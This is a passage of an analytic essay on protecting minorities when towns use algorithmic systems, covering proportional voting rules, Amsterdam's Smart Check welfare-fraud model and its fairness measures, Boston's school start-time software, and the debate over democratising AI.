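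Sharing out welfare, as Thiele's rule does, can be worse for minorities than sharing out power, as Phragmén's does. Phragmén objected to Thiele's rule with an example that applies equally well to town projects. Suppose 4,000 residents are choosing five projects. All of them want a bridge repaired, 3,000 also want four road schemes, and the other 1,000 want four footpaths. Phragmén's rule funds the bridge, three roads and one footpath. Thiele's funds the bridge and all four roads, by 7,850 points to 7,750, because the minority already benefits from the bridge. The footpath supporters could guarantee themselves a footpath by pretending not to want the bridge, but the bridge would then tie with the four roads, and one of those five projects would go unfunded. A town that wants its residents to agree on shared projects therefore has a reason to share out power.

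Neither rule accounts for how much each decision matters. One Slow junction out of ten cuts each walker's loss only from 12 minutes to 10.8. Weighting votes by stakes would address this, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem shows, but the town would first have to agree on the weights.

A minority can do better if it can choose where to spend its votes. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) studies a system in which voters receive a stock of votes to spend over a series of decisions. If every resident had ten votes and the drivers spread theirs evenly over the ten junctions, Fast would get 900 votes at each. The walkers could win the junction outside the clinic by putting all 1,000 of their votes there. But if there were 90 walkers and 910 drivers, the walkers would lose that junction too, by 900 to 910. The drivers could also put more votes on the clinic junction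 if they cared enough about it. Casella and colleagues find that the minority wins only when its preferences are strong and the majority's are weak, so storable votes don't guarantee it a share of the decisions.

These methods all require decisions that the town can make separately. Signals on a main road often work together so that cars meet a row of green lights, and one Slow junction in the middle could hold up traffic at all the others. A council also should not divide up basic rights in this way. If only 10% of residents want welfare claims checked lawfully, the council should still check every claim lawfully, not just a tenth of them.

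### Different settings for different places or people

Sometimes the two sides don't need the same setting. A slow walker could carry a card that asks the signal for more time, and the junction could run on Fast when nobody has asked. In the table, drivers save 0.9 minutes a day under both this rule and proportional shares, but the walkers lose 10.8 minutes under proportional shares and nothing under this rule. A council should find out whether the software can avoid a loss before arguing about how to divide it.

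The cards have drawbacks too. Someone has to decide who qualifies, the system may record where disabled people go, and a visitor without a card wouldn't benefit. A detector that gave more time to anyone still in the road would avoid most of these problems, but it wouldn't shorten the wait to cross.

Varying the settings by place works best for a minority concentrated in one area. Abizadeh defends federalism on these grounds, arguing that it can serve political equality even though it limits what a national majority can do. But the slow walkers live all over town, so no boundary would make them a majority. A new boundary also creates new minorities. *Abizadeh on Majoritarianism* mentions a French-speaking region in Ontario, where English speakers would be outnumbered.

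Local majorities can also treat people worse than national ones do. Gerken argues in *A New Progressive Federalism* that local government now lets minorities and dissenters rule in some places, but acknowledges that Americans used states' rights to defend slavery and Jim Crow segregation laws. Local control over an AI system is therefore safer when minimum protections apply everywhere. For example, each district could set its own crossing times, as long as they give wheelchair users enough time to cross.

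### Minorities that are already powerful

Many rules that protect minorities have protected the wrong ones. Levitsky and Ziblatt point out that these rules have often benefited powerful minorities, such as slaveholders in the American South. In Chile's first election after the dictatorship of Augusto Pinochet, a centre-left coalition won 55% of the vote and most of the elected seats in the Senate. But nine senators appointed by the outgoing regime gave Pinochet's conservative allies a majority.

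A privileged minority can use the same protections to block a fairer public system, as may have happened when parents in Boston stopped a computer-designed timetable of school hours. If 100 residents of a rich street had signals that kept through traffic away from their homes and sent it past 900 poorer households, they would lose any vote. A veto would let them keep the arrangement, and proportional shares might let them keep part of it. Neither a rights floor nor maximin would help them, because an ordinary amount of traffic violates no basic right and they aren't the worst-off. The residents are as numerous as the slow walkers, so distinguishing the two groups requires a rule based on how people are affected, not only on how many there are.

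A protected group may also contain a minority of its own. If the town gives the walkers one Slow junction and lets them choose it each year, 60 who want it by the clinic will always outvote 40 who want it by the market. The walkers could take turns, with the junction by the market two years in every five. The problem is more serious when a group gains power over its members' lives, for instance if a religious community's leaders could decide how welfare software treated women who had left their husbands. A rights floor should therefore belong to individuals and protect them from their own group's leaders as well as from the state.

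### Which losses call for protection

Everyone who loses a vote is in a minority on that question, and a council can't compensate them all. Abizadeh would limit protection to groups whose members share a social position, such as their language, ethnicity, race, class or region. He thinks it would be absurd to give libertarians or Bolsheviks extra power, even if they lose every election.

Ingham and Kolodny reply that the power of numbers can't explain this difference. They imagine a million voters who always follow the Bolshevik party's leaders and 2,000,001 who always vote the opposite way. By Abizadeh's reasoning, the Bolshevik voters would have as little power as a racial minority of the same size. If only the racial minority deserves protection, the reason must be something other than the power of numbers.

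Whether a minority needs protection most plausibly depends on what losing does to its members. Brighouse and Fleurbaey worry mainly that majority rule lets people with little at stake impose a great loss on a few. The slow walkers lose 12 minutes a day so that each driver can save one minute. They can't choose to walk faster, and the same disability also puts them on the losing side of decisions about benches and kerbs. By contrast, a libertarian who loses a vote on library funding can still use the library and try to persuade the neighbours before the next vote.

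The panel owners in the energy community are a harder case. They are 80 households out of 200, so they will lose every vote on the owner-first rule, which would save each of them €12 a month. But they lose on only one issue, their power supply is secure, and the saving would come from their neighbours' bills, so they seem merely to have been outvoted on a preference. Their claim to protection would look stronger if the majority also charged panel owners for every repair, or if some had borrowed money for their panels because the town had promised a certain return.

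A proportional rule partly avoids these judgments. Libertarians with a tenth of the votes would get a tenth of the decisions about park benches, and nobody would have to decide whether they deserved it. This seems fair enough for small, divisible matters, but someone still has to judge how bad large losses are.

### Basic rights and public opinion

Surveys can show a council what residents prefer, but many people think no survey result could justify taking away a basic right. Levitsky and Ziblatt quote the US Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in 1943 that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote; they depend on the outcome of no elections". In their view, a majority must not be able to override individual liberty, including free speech and equality before the law, or the democratic process, so that it can't vote its opponents out of existence. Christiano would also protect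 a minimum of economic resources. Even if 95% of residents said in a survey that welfare software should stop payments to members of an unpopular religion, that result would not give the council permission to do it.

One objection to guaranteeing basic rights is that people also disagree about which rights are basic. Levitsky and Ziblatt admit that the scope of individual rights will always be in some dispute and will change over time. They also cite the US Supreme Court of the early twentieth century as an example of judges going too far, because it struck down laws on child labour, working hours and wages, often on debatable constitutional grounds. Guaranteed rights can therefore protect the strong from the weak if the people who write them choose the wrong ones.

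Corey Brettschneider has a similar worry. He fears that courts would enforce a controversial idea of equality against elected assemblies. Christiano responds by limiting the list to democratic rights, liberal rights and an economic minimum, and leaving all other disputes about justice to ordinary voting. This reduces the disagreement without removing it, because people who accept an economic minimum still disagree about how high it should be. Christiano is also wary of non-democratic limits on majorities, because giving power to "an even smaller minority" is not a reliable way to protect a minority whose rights a majority might violate. The same concern applies when a few engineers set a constraint in traffic software.

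Residents could still reasonably use a survey to choose between a maximum wait of 60 seconds and one of 90, as long as disabled people could get across town under either, but not to remove the limit altogether. If it is unclear how much protection disabled people need, their own answers are better evidence than the town's average, since other residents may not know what a longer wait would prevent disabled people from doing.

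Christiano would judge a court's power to overturn laws by whether the court reliably strikes down laws that violate public equality and reliably leaves the rest in place. He is not sure that American courts meet this standard. A town could test a proposed floor the same way before adopting it. Engineers could apply the floor to a year of recorded traffic, list the settings it would have ruled out, and ask slow walkers which harmful settings it had missed.

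## Two contested public systems: welfare checks in Amsterdam and school hours in Boston

Amsterdam and Boston each tried to make a public service fairer with software, asked the people affected for their views, and then abandoned the result. Amsterdam wanted to choose welfare applications for investigation without discriminating, while Boston wanted to give teenagers more sleep and replace a school timetable that favoured wealthier neighbourhoods. Amsterdam carried on when an official council of welfare recipients and advocates told it to stop, but in Boston, parents with no official role forced the school district to withdraw its new timetable in about two weeks.

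### How Smart Check chose applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. Applicants who need money may have to wait longer for it as a result. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial check. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases, and save €2.4 million a year.

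Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the software flagged any application that scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes how one employee would check the flag, another would investigate, and a third, rather than the software, would decide on the benefit.

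Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. In 2021 the Dutch government resigned after officials, using an algorithm that profiled families, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The city therefore chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to particular characteristics, and left out gender, nationality and postcodes. But the model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the investigators' prejudices. The city admitted that its staff were partly subjective in judging which applications were "investigation-worthy". More than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

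### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, who were welfare recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the council advised the city to end the project, two months before the city's analysts had their first test results.

*Slimme Check* (Openresearch.amsterdam, 2024), the city's account of the project, describes the council's input as valuable and lists three objections. Council members thought it was discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud. They considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on its residents without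 enough transparency or democratic control.

The city accepted much of the first objection but rejected the advice to stop. It removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and used fewer variables overall. According to openresearch.amsterdam, staff also took more care to show they were using personal data responsibly.

Removing variables could not resolve the council's other objections. A model that treated every group identically would still process the data of the 97% of applicants who had committed no fraud. The city could reply that caseworkers already read every application and that Smart Check would spare some people an investigation, but in 2022 nobody knew whether the software would reduce the number of investigations. The objection about democratic control also turned out to be well founded. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, told the Pulitzer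 Center investigation that councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had set for starting the pilot. She said officials informed them without asking for a vote.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have supported it because its members were too emotional about the benefits system. He may have been right that no redesign would have satisfied them. But if the city was willing to hear only advice on how to build Smart Check, it should have told the council at the first meeting.

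### Four ways to measure unfairness

Even people who agree that Smart Check should treat Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally have to choose what to make equal. The table gives four measures for the city's original model, before the city tried to correct any bias. The figures are Lighthouse Reports' percentages converted to people per 1,000 applicants in each group, rounded to whole numbers.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
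|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How many applicants does the model flag? | 346 of 1,000 (34.6%) | 530 of 1,000 (53.0%) |
| False positive share | How many applicants does it flag wrongly? | 137 of 1,000 (13.7%) | 177 of 1,000 (17.7%) |
| False positive rate | Of those who need no investigation, how many does it flag? | 137 of 530 (25.9%) | 177 of 403 (43.9%) |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, how many need no investigation? | 137 of 346 (39.6%) | 177 of 530 (33.3%) |

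The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the false discovery rate, by which it looks biased against Dutch applicants. About half of the applicants in these figures needed investigation, far more than caseworkers usually flag, so the table is better evidence of differences between the groups than of how many people the model would flag in practice.

Each measure reflects a different complaint. Someone who considers every investigation a burden, even a justified one, will care about the share flagged. An applicant who has filled in every form correctly will care about the false positive rate, which is their chance of being investigated needlessly. Someone who thinks a flag should be equally strong evidence regardless of who receives it will care about the false discovery rate. Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, so that wrongful investigations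 would fall evenly across groups. Officials thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

Equalising the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, as the city chose to do, can still leave non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation more likely to face one. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 applicants in each group. Only 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, so their false positive rate would be 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants, making them almost a third more likely to be wrongly flagged. If the city had instead equalised the false positive rate at 26%, the model would have wrongly flagged about 104 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 137 of every 1,000 Dutch ones, so people could reasonably object to either result.

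A short calculation shows why better engineering can't remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that needs investigation and *s* the share that the model flags. Both sides of this equation give the false positive share:

*s* × false discovery rate = (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

When *p* differs between two groups, at least one of *s*, the false discovery rate and the false positive rate must differ too, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. Lighthouse Reports go further and say that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. That doesn't follow from the equation, because a bad enough model could improve on all the measures at once.

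The three measures of false positives and false discoveries also use the investigators' judgment as the correct answer. If investigators had wrongly labelled 50 non-Dutch applicants as investigation-worthy, and the model flagged those 50, the flags would count as correct on these three measures. None of the four measures in the table limits the total number of investigations. A model that wrongly flagged 40% of each group would have equal false positive shares, but the Participation Council's complaint about proportionality would be stronger.

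### Reweighting and the pilot

The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few authorities do before introducing such a system, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

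Analysts then tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigation and more to those whose applications had not. For Western applicants they did the reverse. In a hypothetical example, if 100 non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigation counted as 0.8 each, and 100 whose applications had not counted as 1.2 each, the model would learn as if 40% of these applicants had needed investigation, not 50%.

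After the reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, but the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The original model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and the reweighting widened that gap too. Nationality was not one of the 15 characteristics, so the correction had to work through characteristics that correlate with it. Changing their influence also changes the scores of everyone else who has them. A city spokesperson said that the bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model that was fair to migrants overall might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

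From April to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The extra flags probably arose because more than half of the training cases needed investigation, while far fewer of the real applications did, so the model needed a higher threshold. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the need for a higher one does not explain why the bias changed direction.

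The city's account is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that Smart Check appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It gives no figures, so Lighthouse Reports' analysis is the stronger evidence on the number of investigations. However, the city ran the calculations for that analysis itself and could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. The city may be right that the bias analysis was inconclusive. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, the reported gap would amount to about 88 women and 72 men wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

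De Koning's team wanted about another year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain the model did not discriminate, and the city council agreed the following April. The work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but its entry still says the model can judge better than staff which applications to investigate. Leaving that claim in place after a bad test makes the register less useful to claimants.

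Discrimination continued after the pilot ended, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own tests had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and said the council had always said so. She and other advocates had wanted the city to focus on the cost of living, paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants.

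### How Boston's software set school hours

Boston staggers its school hours so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning. In 1990 the city divided its public schools among three starting times, 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. It planned to rotate the times every five years so that no school would always have the worst one, but it never did. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) also shows that elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods tended to start later, and that poorer high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

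Bertsimas and his two doctoral students at MIT built software to choose new times for all 125 schools. After consulting the community, the district gave it four main goals. It should have more high school students start after 8:00 and fewer elementary pupils finish after 4:00, give priority to schools with many special education students, and save money on buses that the district could spend in classrooms. The district also wanted the software to meet these goals equitably. In simplified form, the software looked for the timetable with the lowest total cost:

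total cost = *w*₁ × early high school starts + *w*₂ × late elementary finishes + *w*₃ × bad times for special education + *w*₄ × bus costs

District officials chose the weights, *w*₁ to *w*₄, which set how much each goal matters. The researchers explored tens of thousands of possible trade-offs. In The Regulatory Review's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*, the law professor Ellen Goodman notes that the district also considered a goal of changing as little as possible, but other goals took priority. There was therefore little to discourage the software from moving a school's start time by two hours if that helped with buses and high schools.

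The search method made individual exceptions difficult. The software repeatedly selected a few schools and found their best times while keeping the others fixed, until it could find no more improvements. After that, changing one school's time would not improve the overall score and would usually worsen it. The district had no rule for how much worse a score it would accept to grant a school's request. The district's suggestions for unhappy families, as reported by WBUR (2017), included after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to another school, but not running the software again for one school.

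### What the survey asked families

Boston Public Schools surveyed 6,365 parents and 2,102 school staff, who rated every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale from 1 to 7. The most popular times were between 8:00 and 8:30, but people disagreed even within a single school. *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), the district's presentation to its governing School Committee, concluded that "there is no consensus". It gave the example of a large elementary school where each time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it.

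That example shows little more than that parents were not unanimous. It would hold whether one parent in 76 disliked a start time or 75 did. Cost was the stronger argument against following the survey. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that each extra point of community satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. The district therefore stopped trying to maximise satisfaction and pursued the broader goals.

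The satisfaction score also involved several choices about whose views counted. Parents' answers had twice the weight of staff's. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that their favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite 0. A parent who rated the best time 7 and the worst 6 therefore had as much influence as one who rated them 7 and 1, even if the second parent would lose a job over a bad start time. To steady the results at schools with few replies, the researchers added three imaginary parents to every school, each with the average preferences of all parents surveyed. At a school where only three real parents replied, the imaginary ones supplied half of the parents' score. Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates, so the citywide average made up more of their parents' scores.

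Critics said the survey had also asked the wrong question. *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students* (2017), a Bay State Banner article by the Boston Education Justice Alliance, argued that a fair process would have represented all parents, including those who needed translation. The alliance, which works with parents and students, accepted that most parents at the district's meetings wanted high schools to start later. But it said that nobody had asked them whether elementary schools should start earlier, and that none of them knew more schools would begin at 7:30 or earlier.

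This is partly right. Parents had rated 7:15 and 7:30 in the survey, so the district knew how they felt about those times. But they rated each time only for their own child. The district didn't ask whether they would accept an early start for a six-year-old so that a sixteen-year-old could sleep later. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) reported that few parents had understood that later starts for teenagers would lead to earlier starts for younger children.

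### Who would have gained and lost

The School Committee unanimously approved the new policy on 6 December 2017, and the district announced each school's hours the next day. Chakrabarti and Bruzek (2017) reported that 105 of the 125 schools (84%) would have new times. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. But 17 elementary schools would move by two hours or more, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), with some starting at 7:15 instead of 9:30.

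WGBH gave the district's figures for elementary pupils of different races.

| Elementary pupils | Starting before 8:00 in 2017 | Starting before 8:00 under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | Just under half |
| Black | 31% | Just under half |
| Latino | 27% | Just under half |

The plan would have closed the racial gap in early starts by giving them to more children in every group. The share of Black elementary pupils starting before 8:00 would have risen by almost 20 percentage points. The plan would count as progress if fairness means narrowing the difference between groups, but not if it means improving the position of the worse-off group. QUEST, a Boston parents' group, asked in *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times* whether a plan that distributes hardship equitably is a good plan.

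The results for the whole school system look better. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, the second part of Goodman's essay, reports that about 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started school between 8:00 and 9:00. Previously, white students had the highest share starting in that hour, at 39%. The improvement came from high schools. A Black family with a teenager would probably have gained, while one with a seven-year-old might well have lost, and many families had children of both ages.

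Superintendent Tommy Chang told parents that the new timetable would be more racially balanced because the software had not used race. That is a weak explanation, since Smart Check didn't use nationality and still produced a large gap between nationalities. Software can widen or narrow gaps between groups without data on who belongs to them, so officials have to check the results.

Equal shares of early starts would also affect some families more than others. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and two other organisations argued that parents of colour more often had low-paid jobs with inflexible hours. A school day ending at 1:15 or 1:55 might inconvenience a parent who can work from home but cost another parent part of their wages. The organisations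 also said that no research supported a 7:15 start for young children. The district argued that younger children cope better with early mornings than teenagers do, but Chang and members of the School Committee acknowledged that there was little research on starts this early.

### Two explanations of the protests

Within days, an online petition against the timetable had nearly 9,000 signatures. About 200 opponents came to a School Committee meeting, some with signs reading "Families over algorithms". On 22 December the district announced that it would not introduce the new times the following autumn. It kept the software's bus routes, which had already taken 50 buses off the road and saved almost $5 million. But it gave up the much larger savings it had expected from the new hours.

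One explanation is that better-off families blocked a fairer plan. *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (Ito, 2018) describes how Ito, an MIT professor, came to this view after first helping to write a newspaper article supporting the protest. Bertsimas and his students showed him a photograph of the protesting parents. Nearly all were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the school population. Ito suspects that families who gained from the plan paid less attention to it, while those who stood to lose good hours marched on City Hall. He believes people would have preferred the new timetable overall if they had understood what it was for.

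Critics of the plan instead blamed the protests on the district, which they said had shown families a finished result and treated their objections as a failure to understand it. The Boston Education Justice Alliance said the discussion should have begun with respect for students and families. Roy Karp, a parent, told WBUR that the timetable was a "fait accompli" and that the district often announced major changes first and reacted to families afterwards. Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother of five who already couldn't afford after-school care, asked at the meeting who would pay for it when school ended earlier.

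The photograph is weak evidence of what absent families wanted. Parents who work evenings, lack childcare or speak little English are less likely to attend a meeting, whatever they think of the timetable. Organisations that speak for Black and immigrant families also opposed the plan, so the claim that only privileged parents objected is false. But their opposition doesn't show that most of those families were against it, because nobody surveyed them about the finished timetable. After the withdrawal, Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times* still supported later high school starts, but called for a fuller assessment of racial equity and earlier consultation, and objected to balancing the transport budget at the expense of the youngest children.

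Both explanations could be true. Wealthier parents may have had the time and connections to stop the plan, and it may also have been bad for many poorer families with young children. Withdrawing the plan protected those children from a 7:15 start, but left most high school students, including the poorest, with the early hours that everyone had agreed were harmful.

Ito reports that the researchers could also have added constraints to prevent extreme results, such as a school day that ended at 1:30. A one-hour limit on any school's change would have been a floor that no saving on buses could outweigh. It would probably also have reduced the savings and other students' gains. Goodman suggests that even families who would gain from a fairer timetable might have given up some of that fairness for stability, but this is a guess because nobody asked them.

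### Who was counted, and who could refuse

The table compares how the two cities consulted people and who could stop each system.

| | Smart Check | Boston's timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Welfare recipients and their advocates | Parents, staff and some students |
| Weight | The bias correction covered nationality but not sex or parenthood | Officials weighted the goals, and parents counted twice as much as staff in the survey |
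| Representation | A standing council of up to 15 people | People who answered the survey or came to meetings, plus a working group |
| Power to say no | The alderman and city council, but not the Participation Council | The district, which gave way to protests |

Amsterdam left out some people who had a claim to be heard. The Participation Council spoke for people on welfare, but Smart Check screened people applying for it, some of whom had never received benefits. De Zwart also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Those people had a great deal at stake in how the city spent its money, but they were not part of a project about suspicious applications.

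Boston considered some people's interests without giving them much say. Special education was one of the software's goals, but a mother of a child with complex medical needs wrote in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS Parent* that the special education parents' council heard about the policy only two days before the announcement. The district's presentation lists a meeting with that council on 13 November 2017, two days before it presented its proposal to the School Committee. By then, parents could comment on the policy but had little chance to correct officials' assumptions about what a disabled child's morning involves.

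The Participation Council had the better form of representation. Its members knew the welfare system, had time to study Smart Check, and saw the design early enough to change it. But the council was small, and the survey by Dong and colleagues found that welfare claimants differ widely in what they want from AI. The city could have used such a survey to check whether other claimants shared the council's view before overruling it. Instead, it went ahead with the pilot despite the council's refusal, and discontinued the council in 2024. Openresearch.amsterdam nevertheless credits participation with a crucial role in the project's development, which is true of the choice of variables but not of the decision to proceed.

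Boston's protesters had much more power and a weaker claim to speak for others. Their success depended on numbers, publicity and the support of five city councillors, so a smaller or poorer group with an equally good complaint might have failed. They also rejected the new schedule as a whole. Goodman criticises the district for giving families no way to contest a result or see how changing one school's hours would affect the rest. If families had been able to do both, a school facing a two-hour change might have won an adjustment without the city giving up later starts for teenagers.

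Neither case shows what the affected people would have chosen. Amsterdam never asked claimants to choose between the false positive share and the false positive rate, and Boston never asked families to set the weights. The outcomes are also hard to judge. Boston's timetable never came into force, so nobody knows how much longer teenagers would have slept or how many parents would have had to change jobs. According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. One council and one wave of protest are too few to show that consulting people generally makes a system fairer.

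San Francisco later tried a different process with two of the Boston researchers. According to UVA Darden, the researchers gave officials a spreadsheet tool that produced a new timetable from selected constraints in tens of seconds, whereas Boston's software had taken about 30 minutes. They aimed for timetables that were good enough rather than the best possible one. The district introduced new hours in the 2021–22 school year and saved about $5.5 million a year on buses. In a survey a year later, a majority of elementary school parents and staff approved. These results are encouraging, but the comparison with Boston is loose because California law already required later starts and schools were reopening after the pandemic, which had already disrupted families' routines. Officials used the tool, so San Francisco also did not test what would happen if parents set the constraints.

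## Who has the authority to settle the values

Officials in Amsterdam overruled a panel of welfare recipients, while officials in Boston gave way to a crowd. Elected councils seem the obvious bodies to make the final decision in such disputes, since voters chose them and can remove them. Many researchers also call for "democratizing AI", which usually means involving more of the public in more decisions about AI, from design to daily use.

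### Five objections to wider participation

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes this call and makes five objections:

- The call has weak grounds, because AI does not create the kind of power that needs new democratic approval.
- It is redundant, because it overlaps with institutions that already govern AI.
- Participation takes a lot of time and money, which leads to injustice because the worst-off people have the least of both.
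- Participation is morally short-sighted, because the public overlooks things and creates moral problems of its own.
- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt the call. If hiring software discriminates, for example, a vote will not necessarily make it fair.

Himmelreich thinks participation is worth the many resources it takes where an institution coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives, or involves them in a system of cooperation. He argues that AI adds none of these. A tax office that uses software to choose whom to audit has coercive power, but it had that power before it bought the software.

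Himmelreich still wants democratic control of AI. He would improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that carry out public decisions, instead of asking more people to take part in more decisions.

### Respect and power

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, object that many arguments about participation are based only on results. If better results were the only reason to involve people, a city could stop whenever experts did better alone. Wielinga and Buijsman think officials also have a duty to the people they affect to treat them as equals, a fuller version of Baum's procedural reason. They take two requirements from research on courts. People need a chance to be heard ("voice"), and decision-makers must be willing to consider people's needs and make this clear to them ("benevolence").

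Wielinga and Buijsman cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. People thought the algorithm was fairer when they could try other divisions, discuss them and change the result, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. The finding may show the value of having a say, but Wielinga and Buijsman admit that people may simply have discovered that the algorithm's division was hard to improve. The experiment also measured how fair the process seemed, and officials could make a process seem fair by listening politely and then ignoring what they heard.

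Their other argument relies on the political theorist Iris Marion Young's idea of domination rather than on impressions. Domination occurs when some people can set the conditions of other people's actions without giving them comparable influence in return. Civil servants who design welfare checks without consulting anyone outside the office have this kind of power over claimants.

In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) agree with Himmelreich that participation is expensive, and think it has to shift power to justify the expense. Developers who choose whom to invite and which suggestions to accept keep all the power they had before, like a benevolent dictator who treats people well but can stop at any time. Maas and Moreno Inglés therefore want the law to require that an independent party, trained in involving stakeholders, take part in the design process. This party would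 suggest whom to include and check how developers used what people told them. Developers would have to publish the input and their response, and participants could contest that response. However, a city that chose and paid the independent party itself would keep much of its power.

Part of the dispute is over what democratizing AI means, as Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) observe in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They reject eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accept that democratization may have real drawbacks.

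### Which objections survive for public infrastructure

The objection that there are weak grounds for requiring democratic approval fails for most public infrastructure. Welfare offices and traffic authorities have coercive power and people can rarely avoid them, so they meet Himmelreich's own conditions for requiring it. But these bodies usually answer to an elected council already, which strengthens the objection that wider participation is redundant.

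Wielinga and Buijsman reply that laws leave many important choices open. A law might require generative AI to watermark its output, for example, but that doesn't mean voters have agreed that firms may replace translators with watermarked AI. They also cite research on Dutch municipalities in which civil servants, not politicians, decided to develop algorithms. Amsterdam's councillors, for instance, learned of Smart Check only in the month set for its pilot. If the council in the invented town voted to buy signal software that "reduces delay", and an engineer then decided that this meant drivers' delay, no elected official would have chosen Fast over Slow.

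The redundancy objection is therefore right about who should normally have the final say, but it assumes that the elected body actually made the decision. A useful test is whether councillors voted on the specific choice after seeing how it would affect each group. If they did, giving a second body equal power needs a strong justification, which could be that the councillors ignored the people affected. Wielinga and Buijsman argue that a system can dominate such people even if a law explicitly permits it, and persistent minorities are the most likely to be in this position.

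The objection that panels take too many resources largely holds. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies a Dutch city whose public register lists 18 algorithmic systems in use. If the city gave each system a panel like Snohomish County's, with 40 people meeting for three weekends of 14 hours each, residents would spend 40 × 42 × 18 = 30,240 hours in meetings. A city therefore has to reserve panels for systems that involve high stakes and real disagreement.

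Paying participants makes the burden fairer. Wielinga and Buijsman also suggest asking participants mainly to govern a system, for example by setting limits on it, because helping to design it takes more work. They cite the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who compares some demands on excluded groups to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will be accessible. They accept that many people on unemployment benefits cannot work and so may be unable to take part either, in which case officials have to learn about their needs in other ways, such as informal conversations.

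Himmelreich is also right that the public can overlook things. A panel of drivers and pedestrians might forget about ambulances, which is a good reason to give it expert advice and to protect basic rights from its decisions. But experts overlook things too, so this risk doesn't justify leaving residents out.

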